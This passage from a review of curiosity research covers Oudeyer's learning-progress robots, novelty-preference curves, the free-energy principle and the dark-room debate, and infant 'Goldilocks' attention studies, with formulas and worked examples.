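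Oudeyer and colleagues solved this by measuring progress separately for each kind of situation. Their algorithm, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, derives the kinds from its own experiences. It stores each experience as a list of numbers containing the sensor readings, the action taken and the sensor readings that followed. At first all experiences belong to a single region. When a region has collected about 250 experiences, the algorithm splits it in two at a value of one sensor or motor setting, chosen to make the outcomes within each part as similar as possible. It splits the new regions the same way as they fill up.

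Each region has its own predictor and its own list of past errors. In the experiments the predictor simply looked up the most similar past experience. The region's learning progress is the drop in its average error:

$$LP_R(t) = \bar{e}_R(t-15) - \bar{e}_R(t)$$

Here $\bar{e}_R(t)$ is the average of roughly the last 25 errors in region $R$, and $t$ counts visits to that region, not seconds. If the robot stops biting things for an hour and then starts again, the comparison still uses the errors from before the break. A new region inherits its parent's list of errors, so it has an estimate of progress from the start.

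To choose an action, the robot samples possible actions, finds the region each would fall in, and takes the action whose region has recently shown the most progress. Sometimes it acts at random instead. The robot looks only one step ahead. Oudeyer and colleagues left out longer planning so that any pattern in the robot's behaviour would come from the measure of progress.

### What the robots did

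Their simpler experiment resembles the four channels. A simulated two-wheeled robot was in a room with a toy, and tried to predict its distance from the toy after each action. An action set the speed of each wheel and the pitch of a sound. Sounds in one band of pitches made the toy jump to the robot, so the distance was always close to zero. Sounds in another band stopped the toy, so the distance depended on how the robot moved, and the robot could learn this relationship with effort. Sounds in the remaining band made the toy move at random.

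For the first 250 steps the robot made sounds of every pitch. It then concentrated on the easy band. Once it could predict the result there, it moved to the harder band and began to vary its wheel speeds. It rarely used the random band. It started with no information that the bands existed or that pitch mattered more than speed.

Oudeyer and colleagues also measured how well the curious robot could predict results in the harder band, and compared it with robots that acted at random or sought the largest expected error. The random robot led at first, because a third of its actions fell in the harder band while the curious robot was still exploring the easy one. The curious robot overtook it after about 3,000 actions. Over 100 repetitions, the curious robot reached its final level about 2.6 times as fast as the random robot, and with a smaller error. The error-seeking robot spent much of its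 time in situations with nothing to learn. Schmidhuber's test had not included a comparison with an error-seeking agent.

The better-known experiment used AIBO, Sony's robot dog, on a baby's play mat. The robot could turn its head, crouch and bite, or swing a leg to hit something, but it couldn't walk. It could set the angle, depth or strength of each movement. Its three sensors detected whether a toy was in view, whether something was in its mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of its head. One toy could be bitten and another hit. The robot could detect that it had hit the second toy only if it was looking at it, so random movements seldom triggered the biting or swinging sensors.

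In the run that the paper describes in detail, the robot's behaviour went through these stages:

1. It tried all its movements about equally often, and usually saw no toy.
2. It stopped biting and bashing and only moved its head.
3. It practised biting in every direction, mostly at nothing.
4. It practised bashing, again without looking anywhere in particular.
5. It went back to moving its head, but now around one of the toys, which slipped in and out of view.
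6. It bit the toy that could be bitten, and often succeeded. It returned to this a little later.
7. It looked at the other toy while bashing it, and often made it swing.

The robot moved from looking to biting to bashing because it went where its errors were falling fastest, which was the easiest activity it had not yet learned. Looking involves two settings, biting three and bashing four, so each activity takes longer to learn than the one before.

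To find out how typical this was, the researchers recorded several thousand of the robot's actions, built a simulation from them and ran it 200 times. In 34 per cent of the runs, the robot followed the full sequence from looking, through aimless biting and bashing, to biting and bashing the right toys. It reached a period of successful biting in every run and a period of successful bashing in 78 per cent. In some runs it took up bashing before biting. Oudeyer and colleagues compare this with the way some infants crawl before they can sit.

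The comparison is suggestive, but the designers did a lot to make the stages possible. They gave the robot ready-made movements and simple sensors, put tags on the toys so that it could see them, and let every toy come to rest before the next action. They don't present the system as a model of human development, and they doubt that learning progress could be a child's only motive. The experiment does show that an orderly sequence of interests can arise without a preset timetable. A psychologist who saw only the robot's behaviour might have attributed the stages to maturation.

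### Curves written by hand

There is a more direct way to make an agent prefer moderate novelty, which is to write the preference into its reward. Wilhelm Wundt proposed in the nineteenth century that people enjoy stimulation most at an intermediate strength. Wu (2015), in *Computational Curiosity*, traces Berlyne's inverted U back to this idea. In the early 2000s the design researchers Rob Saunders and John Gero gave the curve to artificial agents that generated and judged abstract pictures. Each agent compared a picture with a store of typical pictures it had built up from experience, and the distance to the nearest match was the picture's novelty. The agent then converted novelty $n$ into interest by subtracting one S-shaped curve from another. In a simple form:

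$$I(n) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(n-a)}} - \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(n-b)}}, \qquad a < b$$

The first term represents the pleasure of something new, and the second represents the discomfort of something too new. Interest peaks halfway between $a$ and $b$. The designer picks both numbers, and so decides in advance how much novelty the agent will like.

A reward for progress includes no such number, and Schmidhuber stresses that his theory needs no ideal ratio of the expected to the unexpected. In Oudeyer (2018), *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, a preference for intermediate difficulty emerges from the search for progress, because the learner has no error left to remove in easy activities and cannot improve at impossible ones. Which activities are of intermediate difficulty depends on the learner and changes as it learns.

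An agent rewarded for intermediate prediction error and one rewarded for learning progress both avoid the constant channel and the fair coin, so they can look the same. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten separates them, because even a model that has learned the bias keeps an average squared error of 0.09. If the first agent's reward is a hand-written curve over error that peaks near 0.1, it will keep watching this coin for as long as the coin runs. The progress maximiser will stop watching once it has learned the bias, because its predictions no longer improve. An intermediate error can come from something half-learned or from something fully learned but slightly random, and a reward that depends only on the size of the error can't distinguish the two.

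Wu prefers to build in the causes of curiosity explicitly, including novelty, conflict and complexity, partly because people don't behave like ideal learners. They can be curious about something even when they know they can learn little from it. This is a fair reason to draw a curve when the aim is to imitate people, but a weaker one when the aim is to explain them, because the curve already contains the preference that needs explaining.

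### The trouble with measuring progress

Progress is harder to measure than error because it is the difference between two errors, and chance affects both. Suppose the model's prediction for the fair coin has drifted to 0.6. Its error is then 0.16 for heads and 0.36 for tails. If the agent compares 25-flip averages taken 15 flips apart, luck alone typically produces an apparent gain or loss of about 0.02. A pattern whose error falls steadily from 0.25 to 0 over 200 visits makes true progress of 0.019 over the same interval. At any given moment, the coin's apparent progress has roughly a one-in-five chance of exceeding the pattern's true progress. Longer averages reduce the noise, but the agent takes longer to notice that learning has begun or stopped.

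Comparing errors on a single observation just before and just after learning from it is even riskier. Oudeyer and colleagues object that this can't work for a learner that memorises. After the coin lands tails, such a learner stores the result and "predicts" that same flip perfectly. Its error drops from 0.25 to 0 with every flip, but it gets no better at predicting the next one. Their algorithm avoids this by recording each error before the predictor receives the answer. Compression progress also avoids it, as long as the description length includes whatever the compressor has memorised.

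The confidence module in Schmidhuber's 1991 design can also generate reward when the world model's predictions haven't improved. If the module initially estimates the error at the coin as 0.5, the agent receives reward while that estimate falls to 0.25.

An agent rewarded for progress also has trouble getting started, because progress is zero until learning begins, and learning can't begin until the agent pays attention. When the hard channel comes within the agent's reach, its error is still a flat 0.25, so the agent can't detect the change and has to try the channel for some other reason. The algorithm of Oudeyer and colleagues relies on chance. The robot typically acts at random 35 per cent of the time, though their account of the simulated room mentions 15 per cent. With four channels, a rate of 35 per cent gives each one about one random visit in every eleven steps, which is enough.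 A robot with thousands of things to try might never visit the right one often enough to detect a change in its error. A skill that improves only after long practice is even harder to learn, because the agent may give up shortly before it would have started to improve.

An agent rewarded for error doesn't have this difficulty. It readily goes to the hard channel and may be there when the rule becomes learnable, but it goes to the coin just as readily.

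### Built in or discovered

Schmidhuber argues that, in principle, an agent with unlimited computing power would not need a built-in reward for curiosity. Given only external reward, it would work out for itself whether curiosity was useful in its environment, and explore only if it was. He still recommends building curiosity in, because a real agent has limited time and most of what it does brings no external reward. He assumes that a better understanding of the past generally helps with the future, and sets aside the cases in which curiosity does harm.

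A later experiment that Oudeyer describes shows how useful the shortcut can be. A humanoid robot sits in front of two joysticks, one of which controls a toy crane that can push a ball beyond the robot's reach. If the robot is rewarded only when the ball moves, it makes no progress, because random arm movements hardly ever touch a joystick, let alone move it the right way. Researchers instead let the robot set its own goals for its hand and for each object, and practise those at which it was improving. Within a few hours, it learned to control its hand, which led it to the joysticks, then the crane and finally the ball.

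The ball's reward played no part in getting the robot there. A robot trained on that reward alone would have had almost no experience from which to learn that exploring leads to reward. To become curious on its own, it would have needed other tasks in which exploring led to a reward often enough for training to reinforce it.

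## 2010–2020: Would an agent that minimises prediction error avoid novelty?

Predictive processing, an influential theory of the brain, includes no reward for curiosity like the one Schmidhuber and Oudeyer gave their machines. According to the theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input, and perception, learning and action all serve to reduce the error in those predictions. The philosopher Andy Clark explains in *A nice surprise?* (2017) that a person who expects to see her cat but sees a computer screen can remove the error by changing the prediction, or by turning her head until the cat comes into view. The brain also estimates each error's reliability, which Clark calls its precision, and errors with high precision have more influence on what she perceives and does.

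The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed a broader version, the free-energy principle, which is meant to apply to every living thing. An organism survives only within certain limits of temperature, blood sugar and so on, so it has to avoid states that would be surprising for its kind. It can't compute surprisal directly, because it would have to add up every hidden cause that might have produced what it senses. As Friston (2010) argues in *Some free-energy puzzles resolved*, it can instead minimise variational free energy, which is never lower than surprisal:

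$$F = \mathbb{E}_{q(x)}\left[\log_2 q(x) - \log_2 p(o,x)\right] = -\log_2 p(o) + D_{KL}\left[q(x)\,\|\,p(x \mid o)\right]$$

Here $o$ is the observation, $x$ is the hidden state behind it, $p$ is the agent's model, $q(x)$ is its belief about $x$ after the observation, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. The first term on the right is surprisal. The second is the gap between the agent's belief and the ideal one. The agent closes this gap through perception and changes the observation through action.

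### The dark-room argument

Critics of the theory argue roughly as follows:

1. Everything the brain does serves to minimise prediction error.
2. An agent can lower its prediction error by choosing what it senses.
3. In a dark, silent room almost nothing changes, so prediction error is close to zero.
4. An agent with no other aim would therefore find such a room and stay there.
5. People and other animals don't do this. They play and explore, and they find long confinement in such a room unpleasant.
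6. So the brain must do something besides minimise prediction error.

Anyone in the room would get hungry and leave, but the critics want to know why minimising prediction error would make her get up. *The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) quotes the philosopher Colin Klein's argument that hunger is easy to predict. Someone lying in the dark could accurately forecast that she will get hungrier and hungrier and then die. A defender can deny step 3 by claiming that error in the room is high after all, or deny step 4 by claiming that an agent would leave even though error there is low.

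### Expecting light and food

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) is a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, denies step 3. Surprisal depends on the agent's model as well as its input, and an agent that evolved to expect light, food and movement would find a dark room very surprising. Similarly, someone who arrives for a football match is surprised to find the ground empty, although nothing is happening there. Cave animals do live in the dark, but their models presumably predict it.

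Step 3 confuses a room's entropy with the agent's average surprisal in that room. Suppose an agent's model gives darkness a probability of 1 per cent and divides the other 99 per cent equally among 16 lit scenes. One room is always dark, and another shows the 16 scenes at random, each equally often. The dark room is more predictable, because its entropy is zero and the lit room's is 4 bits. But the agent's average surprisal is 6.6 bits in the dark room and only 4.0 bits in the lit one.

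Friston's reply works only while the agent keeps its model. If the agent learns from experience, it will come to expect darkness after enough time in the dark. Once it gives darkness a probability of 99 per cent, its surprisal there is about 0.01 bits and it has no reason to leave. The reply therefore needs some expectations that experience can't revise. Sun and Firestone consider the candidate "I drink water when I'm thirsty". People seem to revise that one, for example when the water is unsafe or they are on hunger strike. A modeller can add an exception for each case, but the prediction then only describes what people do, without explaining it.

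In the conversation, Thornton presses a different objection. He imagines four camera robots filming a football match when a pink blob appears in view. All four minimise surprise, but they assign probabilities differently:

- One expects sharp-edged objects, and crashes into a barrier while trying to get a clearer view.
- One expects images made of blobs, and does nothing.
- One expects texture, and wanders around the stadium until it finds a tartan flag.
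- One understands football, recognises the blob as an elephant on the pitch, and flees.

Thornton argues that the theory is true by definition if it allows any model, and implies that agents sit in the dark if it allows none. Friston answers that natural selection narrows the choice of model, because each environment has one model with the lowest average free energy. Clark doubts this because many species survive in the same wood.

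Friston's reply refutes the claim that every agent that minimises surprise must end up in a dark room, but it doesn't explain why such an agent would be curious. An agent that expects light, food and movement could spend its whole life in one bright room with plenty of food.

### Whether learning pays for itself

In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) reject step 4. They argue that exploring raises prediction error for a while but teaches the agent something that lowers it later, so an agent that minimises error in the long run has to be curious now.

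An example with two rooms shows when this is true. One room contains a lamp that has a 90% chance of being on at each look, and the agent has already learned this. The other room glows red or blue all day, depending on a coin toss each morning. Until now the agent has looked into the coloured room only once a day, so it could never predict the colour. Today it will take ten looks, all into the same room. The table also includes the first room with its lamp switched off. All figures are in bits.

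| Measure | Flickering lamp | Lamp off (dark) | Coloured room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average surprisal of past looks | 0.47 | 0 | 1 |
| Expected surprisal of the next look | 0.47 | 0 | 1 |
| Expected total surprisal over ten looks | 4.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Expected information gain over ten looks | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An agent that chooses based on past error, or considers only its next look, chooses the flickering lamp over the coloured room. An agent that adds up its expected error over all ten looks chooses the coloured room, because only the first look there is uncertain. Seth and colleagues have this case in mind.

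If the lamp is off, the argument fails. The total error in the dark room is zero however far ahead the agent plans, so nothing offsets the 1 bit of error that the first look at the coloured room would add. Only an agent that values information gain for its own sake still chooses the coloured room. Planning far ahead leads an agent to leave the dark room if it will eventually have to leave anyway, perhaps to find food, and will then need what it could have learned, but not if it can stay forever.

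The length of the plan also matters. If the agent plans only two looks, the flickering lamp totals 0.94 bits and beats the coloured room. Sun and Firestone (2020), answering critics in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, complain that Seth and colleagues don't specify whether the relevant period is a day, a lifetime or the history of the species.

### Expected free energy

Friston and others had already given their agents a more direct reason to explore. In active inference, the part of the theory that deals with action, an agent compares policies, which are possible sequences of actions. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, score a policy by how closely its likely outcomes match the outcomes the agent prefers. This score is the sum of two terms:

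$$Q(\pi) = H\left[P(s \mid \pi)\right] + \sum_s P(s \mid \pi)\,u(s)$$

The first term is the entropy of the outcomes $s$ under policy $\pi$, and the second is their expected utility. The agent pursues an outcome that is much better than the rest, but when the outcomes are about equally good, it does best by visiting all of them. Schwartenbeck and colleagues suggest that this is why people want more variety in chocolate bars than in cars.

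However, variety doesn't always provide information. An agent that likes red and blue equally gets the highest score if it sees each colour half the time. If a fair coin picks the colour at every look, the agent can keep getting that score forever without learning anything.

Expected free energy replaces variety with information. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, write it, for one future step, in a form equivalent to this:

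$$G(\pi) = -\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(o \mid \pi)}\left[\log_2 \tilde{p}(o)\right]}_{\text{extrinsic value}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(o \mid \pi)}\left[D_{KL}\left(q(x \mid o,\pi)\,\|\,q(x \mid \pi)\right)\right]}_{\text{epistemic value}}$$

The agent chooses policies with a low $G$. The distribution $\tilde{p}(o)$ represents its preferences as if they were expectations, with high probabilities for observations it likes. The second term is the expected information gain, and because it has a minus sign, the agent lowers $G$ by choosing observations it expects to be informative.

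Suppose the agent slightly prefers darkness, so that $\tilde{p}$ is 40 per cent for darkness and 30 per cent each for red and blue. If it plans one look at a time, the dark room scores 1.32 bits. The coloured room scores 1.74 bits minus the 1 bit the agent expects to learn, or 0.74, so the agent looks there first. Once it knows the day's colour, it has nothing more to learn, so the coloured room's score rises to 1.74 and the agent goes back to the dark. If $\tilde{p}$ gave darkness more than 50 per cent, the agent would never leave the dark room. If it gave darkness less than a third, the agent would stay in the coloured room even after learning the colour. This agent also avoids the noisy-TV problem, because a light that changed colour at random would give it no information.

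In *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error* (2016), Pezzulo, Cartoni and colleagues reproduced this rise and fall in a simulated rat. Real rats sometimes stop where a maze divides and look both ways, as if deliberating. The simulated rat could pause to recall where it had found food before, which delayed the food but reduced its uncertainty. It paused on early trials, stopped once it had learned where the food was, and started pausing again when the food moved. Its designers had given it a prior belief that the food might move. In this model, the rat seeks information only while it is uncertain.

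Some versions add a third term, for information about how the world works. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) calls this novelty and distinguishes it from information about the world's current state. In the coloured room, the day's colour is information about the state, and it is new every morning. The rule that the colour changes only in the morning is information about how the room works, which the agent needs to learn only once.

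### Where the information term comes from

Seth and colleagues write that the information term arises naturally from the mathematics, without anyone having to bolt it on. Three of the four of them are also the authors of *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, which reaches a less comfortable conclusion. It compares expected free energy with another way to extend free energy into the future:

$$G_{\text{future}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 q(x \mid o,\pi) - \log_2 \tilde{p}(o,x)\right]$$

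$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 q(x \mid \pi) - \log_2 \tilde{p}(o,x)\right]$$

The upper formula starts from the agent's belief after the observation, as free energy does in the present, while the lower one starts from its belief before the observation. The two differ by the expected information gain, which counts in the agent's favour only under the lower formula.

Millidge and colleagues argue that the upper formula is the more natural extension, and that it discourages exploration. Ordinary free energy includes a penalty for changing beliefs, which stops a learner from reading too much into a single observation. An agent that applies this penalty to future observations has a reason to avoid those that would change its beliefs. It can therefore minimise free energy into the future without being curious. Millidge and colleagues propose a third quantity, based on the divergence between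 predicted and desired futures, that does reward gaining information.

More recent work derives expected free energy from ordinary free energy, but with additions. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025) adds "epistemic priors" to the agent's model, alongside its preferences. *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (2026) adds constraints to the minimisation. These derivations show that the information term is compatible with the free-energy principle, but not that the principle requires it.

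Even when an agent's objective includes expected information gain, that term may not affect its behaviour. Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries proved this for a standard type of model in which actions simply shift the state and the sensor is equally noisy everywhere. Every action then has the same expected information gain, so the agent just pursues its preferences. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (Corva, 2026) makes the sensor noisier in some places than in others. In its example, an agent expects to gain 0.79 bits by staying where it is and 0.24 bits by moving away from the sensor's best position, so the information-gain term favours staying.

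### Clark's account of novelty seeking

Clark agrees that the standard reply to the dark-room problem is too easy, because some set of prior expectations can make any behaviour look optimal. He divides the problem into three traps. In the "death trap", an agent sits in the dark until it starves. He thinks predictions about the body prevent this, because changes in blood sugar, temperature and the gut alter the precision of other errors, which makes food more important to a hungry animal. In the "boredom trap", the agent survives but seeks out only what it expects. Evolution could have prevented this by making some individuals more inclined to explore than others, which helps a population find new resources.

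The last trap, which Clark considers the hardest, is that an agent might explore just enough to be useful and still have none of the human appetite for art, games and surprise. Clark rejects the solution of giving the brain a different aim, such as learning progress, because he thinks the right environment can subvert any aim of this kind. An agent that seeks learning progress could spend its life in a dark room with a computer that supplies endless puzzles, each just hard enough to allow steady improvement. One that seeks ever more successful predictions could arrange coloured tiles into larger and larger patterns forever. Oudeyer's robots could presumably be trapped in the same way.

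His own answer is that people live in what he calls designer environments. They write books, invent games, develop theories and found musical traditions, and each of these gives them something new to predict. A pianist reduces her prediction error on one piece of music, but other musicians keep writing new pieces, so her brain can keep finding new errors to minimise.

This explains well why the supply of novelty lasts, but not as well why anyone wants it, because people had to be interested in new things before they could build such a culture. It also can't account for infants a few months old, who look longer at a new picture long before they have learned to value art or science. Clark allows for this by suggesting that a preference for moderate novelty may be innate. If so, the preference came from evolution, and prediction-error minimisation doesn't explain it.

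### The 2020 exchange

Sun and Firestone focus on predictions that agents make about themselves, such as "I don't linger in dark rooms". They accept that an agent with this prediction would leave a dark room, but they compare this explanation to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's attempt to explain all behaviour by reinforcement. The linguist Noam Chomsky had pointed out that children imitate the sounds of cars and aeroplanes although nobody rewards them for it. Skinner answered that the children reinforce themselves, and Chomsky replied that this was either false or so elastic that it could explain anything. Sun and Firestone think self-prediction is open to the same objection. People may not really predict how long they will stay in rooms. If they make such predictions by definition, then any behaviour can be explained the same way, for example by saying that people dance because they predict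 they won't keep still, and no behaviour could count against the theory.

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, reply that brains make optimistic predictions. The body goes on expecting enough glucose during a famine, and the resulting error drives the search for food. Precision determines whether a person acts on a prediction or gives it up. A hunger striker's political expectations temporarily have higher precision than her expectation of food, while a child who expects to be brilliant at maths may revise that expectation after poor results. They add that ordinary psychology can be just as circular, as when it explains that people give to charity because they want to. In their view, the theory makes testable claims once someone specifies an organism's body, environment and initial expectations. Everything else the organism does must then follow from minimising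 long-term error.

Sun and Firestone answer with a "Homeostatic Room", which has a thermostat and a drip that supplies everything the body needs. An agent that optimistically predicted only that its bodily needs would be met should be happy to stay there, but people probably wouldn't be. The optimism could extend to seeing friends and going on hikes, but then what counts as optimistic would depend on what the person wants, and the theory was supposed to explain behaviour without appealing to wants. Pessimistic predictions are also a problem. Someone who predicts that she will drink too much tonight may ask her friends to stop her, but if people act to make their predictions come true, she should drink more instead.

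Seth and colleagues concede that their account may not explain rollercoasters and poetry in detail. They regard the free-energy principle as an untestable framework for producing testable models. Sun and Firestone reply that one can still ask which behaviours the framework helps to explain. They mention people who replay a favourite song, though they learn little from it, and a terminally ill patient who finally takes the trip of a lifetime, though she won't have long to use what she learns. In an unpublished letter, *Predictive Processing*, Klein (2020) adds that a formula can fit behaviour exactly without describing how the brain produces it.

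Van de Cruys and colleagues set a reasonable condition, and infants come close to meeting it. An infant in a habituation experiment sits warm and comfortable on a caregiver's lap, much as if she were in the Homeostatic Room, and she still looks longer at the new picture. Expectations about food and warmth don't predict this. Expected free energy can, because it includes a term for information. A model that instead gives the infant an expectation of seeing new things will fit, but only because the modeller built in the novelty preference.

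### Why a trained agent looks as if it likes predictability

People and animals spend much of their time in familiar places doing familiar things, but this is weak evidence that they act to minimise prediction error. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, explains why in *It's Easy to Overestimate The Degree to which Agents Minimize Prediction Error*. Any agent that has learned its environment well will repeat actions that worked before and return to the kinds of state it values, so it will look as if it seeks predictability, almost whatever its values are. For example, someone who keeps eating the same few dishes may do so because they like them.

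Suppose an agent values only red light, and one room is always red while another changes colour at random. At first the agent tries both rooms. Later it always goes to the red one, where its prediction error is zero. An observer could easily conclude that it wants to avoid error. To test this, the observer could make the red in the other room bright enough that the agent would get more red light there in total. If the agent then switches to that room, it was seeking red light, not avoiding error.

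A defender of the theory replied to Demski that surprise might be bad in itself, but that some of the brain's control systems could expect surprise and send a good signal when it comes. That would explain why people enjoy variety, but only by adding one more expectation to fit the behaviour.

### Which formulations favour novelty

The dark-room argument is sound against some versions of the theory and fails against others:

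| What the agent's choices minimise | Effect on novelty |
|---|---|
| Surprisal of the next observation, under a model that adapts to experience | Avoids it |
| Total future surprisal, under the same kind of model | Avoids it if a dark room is always available; otherwise explores when learning will pay for itself |
| Free energy of the future, in the form Millidge and colleagues consider most natural | Avoids informative observations |
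| Surprisal under fixed expectations | Depends entirely on the expectations |
| Gap between likely and preferred outcomes | Seeks variety when preferences are nearly equal, even if the variety is random |
| Expected free energy | Seeks information, unless preferences outweigh it or every action is equally informative |

Under this theory, a designer can therefore make an agent curious by choosing expected free energy as its objective or by giving it an expectation of change, but training a model to predict does neither.

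## 2012–2014: Infants look away from the too predictable and the too surprising

*The Goldilocks Effect* (Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin, 2012) reported two experiments in which 7- and 8-month-olds were more likely to look away from very predictable or very surprising events than from events in between. An agent that minimised surprisal would look away only from the surprising events, and an agent that sought surprisal would look away only from the predictable ones.

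The idea resembles Berlyne's inverted U, but earlier researchers had no independent measure of how complex a stimulus was for an infant. They mostly judged complexity by eye or inferred it from how long infants looked, which was the behaviour they wanted to explain. Kidd and colleagues instead calculated the surprisal of each event for an ideal learner that had seen the same events as the infant.

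### Boxes that open and close

In the first experiment, 42 infants watched animations of a patterned box that repeatedly opened for a second and closed for a second. A toy was always inside the first time the box opened. After that it appeared with a fixed probability, which the infant could learn only by watching. Each infant saw two animations at each of 21 probabilities, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. Every animation had a new toy and a new box, and the order varied between infants, so a preference for particular toys could not produce the result.

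In the second experiment, 30 infants watched three boxes on a screen, each hiding a different toy. Every two seconds one toy popped up and went back down. The 32 sequences ranged from the same toy every time to a mixture of all three.

Each animation ran until the infant had looked away from the screen for one second, or until 60 seconds had passed. An eye tracker detected looks away automatically, but it sometimes lost the eyes of an infant who was still watching, often because a hand was in the way. The team discarded those trials, which made up 22 per cent of the total in the first experiment and 21 per cent in the second. It also discarded trials with fewer than four events, reasoning that the infant had seen too little to expect anything.

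Kidd and colleagues also excluded trials in which the infant watched for the full minute. These were only 2 and 5 per cent of the total, but they held attention best, and the team's statistical method can normally include them.

### What an ideal learner would expect

The ideal learner counts how often each event has happened. It also starts with a few imaginary observations, so that it never treats an event as impossible merely because it hasn't happened yet. If event $k$ has occurred $n_k$ times out of $N$, and $K$ different events are possible, the probability that it comes next is

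$$P(k) = \frac{n_k + \alpha}{N + K\alpha}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the number of imaginary observations of each event, which Kidd and colleagues set to 1. With one box there are two possible events, toy and no toy. After four appearances in a row, the probability of another is (4 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 5/6, so its surprisal is 0.26 bits. An empty box has a probability of 1/6 and a surprisal of 2.58 bits. After ten appearances in a row, the surprisals are 0.13 and 3.58 bits.

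In the first experiment, infants were least likely to look away when an event had a surprisal of about 1.25 bits, or a probability of 42 per cent. If the toy has appeared twice and been missing three times, its next appearance has a probability of 3/7 and a surprisal of 1.22 bits, very close to that value.

This learner ignores the order of events. For the three boxes, Kidd and colleagues also tried a transitional version, which counts how often each toy has followed each other toy. If the toys have appeared in the order ABABAB, the simple version gives A a probability of 4/9 and a surprisal of 1.17 bits for the next event. The transitional version gives A a probability of 3/5 and a surprisal of 0.74 bits, because A followed both of the earlier Bs.

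### Separating surprisal from time

The graph of these results is U-shaped, with more look-aways at both ends than in the middle. But surprisal can't be extreme at the start of a sequence. After the toy has appeared once, a second appearance has a surprisal of 0.58 bits and an empty box has 1.58 bits. Surprisal gets close to zero or above 3 bits only after several more events. If infants seldom look away in the first few seconds, when everything on the screen is new, few look-aways will fall on events of middling surprisal. The graph would then be U-shaped even if infants paid no attention to probabilities.

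Kidd and colleagues dealt with this through Cox regression, a method that medical researchers use to find out what affects how long patients survive. Looking away takes the place of death:

$$h(t) = h_0(t)\,\exp\left(\beta_1 z + \beta_2 z^2\right)$$

Here $h(t)$ is the chance that an infant who is still watching looks away at event $t$. The baseline $h_0(t)$, which can take any shape, is the usual chance at that point in a sequence, and $z$ is the event's surprisal, measured in standard deviations from the average. The regression therefore tests whether surprisal predicts looking away among events at the same position in a sequence. If $\beta_2$ is positive, the curve relating surprisal to looking away is U-shaped. Unlike ordinary regression, the method also accounts for infants providing no more data on a sequence once they look away.

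In the first experiment, the effect of squared surprisal was 1.05, meaning that an infant was about 1.05 times as likely to look away from an event whose surprisal was one standard deviation from the average as from an event of average surprisal. If the chance of looking away from an average event were 10 per cent, it would rise to about 10.5 per cent.

On its own, this experiment is weak evidence for a Goldilocks effect. The effect is tiny, and its p-value of 0.049 is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The regression also treated every trial as independent, although each infant contributed many, which tends to make p-values too small.

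The effect was much larger in the three-box experiment, at 1.31 with the simple learner (p = 0.013) and 1.43 with the transitional one (p < 0.001). When Kidd and colleagues put both measures into the same regression, only the transitional one still predicted when infants looked away. They took this as evidence that infants track which toy follows which, though the two measures are so closely related that the simpler one is hard to rule out.

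Infants also became more likely to look away as the session went on, probably because they were getting tired. Each successive trial raised the chance by a factor of 1.03, which Kidd and colleagues describe as small compared with the effect of surprisal.

### Sounds, older children and monkeys

Two years later the same researchers repeated the experiment with sounds. In *The Goldilocks Effect in Infant Auditory Attention* (Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin, 2014), 34 infants watched a box open repeatedly to reveal the same toy. Each opening came with a sound, such as a train whistle or a closing door. Only the sequence of sounds varied within a trial, so what the infants saw could not explain when they looked away.

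With the simple learner, the graph again showed a U, with its lowest point near 2 bits. The effect disappeared once the regression controlled for time and other factors (p > 0.7), as it would if the U came from infants' reluctance to look away early. The transitional learner did better, with an effect of 1.15 (p = 0.004). Kidd and colleagues suggest that order may matter more for sounds, which vanish as soon as they occur, or that the study was too small to detect an effect of simple frequency.

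The infants were also 1.69 times as likely to look away when they heard a sound for the first time in a sequence. If they simply preferred novelty, they would have been less likely to look away.

This study lost far more data than the first two. In 41 per cent of trials the infant looked away before the fourth sound, and after all exclusions each infant contributed an average of 11.5 of the 32 sequences. Lowering the minimum to three events gave much the same result. The analysis still provides little information about the first few seconds, when many infants looked away.

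Cubit, Canale and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Attention Preference for Intermediate Predictability in Young Children*, tested 72 children aged three to six with four windows and unfamiliar objects. The children were not told to watch the sequences, which appeared between occasional rounds of an unrelated task meant to keep them interested. The preference for intermediate predictability was small but clear, and about the same under both versions of the learner. It did not differ noticeably between younger and older children, or between children with lower and higher scores on tests of attention and processing speed. However, those comparisons only split the sample in half and checked whether the two curves overlapped, so they could easily have missed a modest difference.

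Wu, Blanchard and colleagues (2022), in *Macaques preferentially attend to intermediately surprising information*, showed three-box sequences to five rhesus monkeys. The monkeys received a drop of water every 1.5 seconds wherever they looked, which kept them taking part without rewarding them for looking at anything in particular. Like the infants, they looked away more when the events were very predictable or very surprising, and they looked most quickly at an object when its appearance was moderately surprising.

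| Experiment | Participants | Squared surprisal, simple learner | Squared surprisal, transitional learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, 2012 | 42 infants | 1.05 (p = 0.049) | None given |
| Three boxes, 2012 | 30 infants | 1.31 (p = 0.013) | 1.43 (p < 0.001) |
| Sounds, 2014 | 34 infants | No reliable effect | 1.15 (p = 0.004) |
| Four windows, 2021 | 72 children | 1.06 (p < 0.001) | 1.06 (p < 0.001) |
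| Three boxes, 2022 | 5 monkeys | Present (p = 0.04), on a different scale | No reliable effect after controls |

Every study found some kind of U-shaped pattern, which makes the result more consistent than many infant findings. But the version of the learner that produced the pattern changed from study to study, and an analysis that tries two versions has two chances to find an effect. Wu and colleagues attribute the monkeys' result to the animals' earlier training on tasks where simple frequencies mattered. They may be right, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the data.

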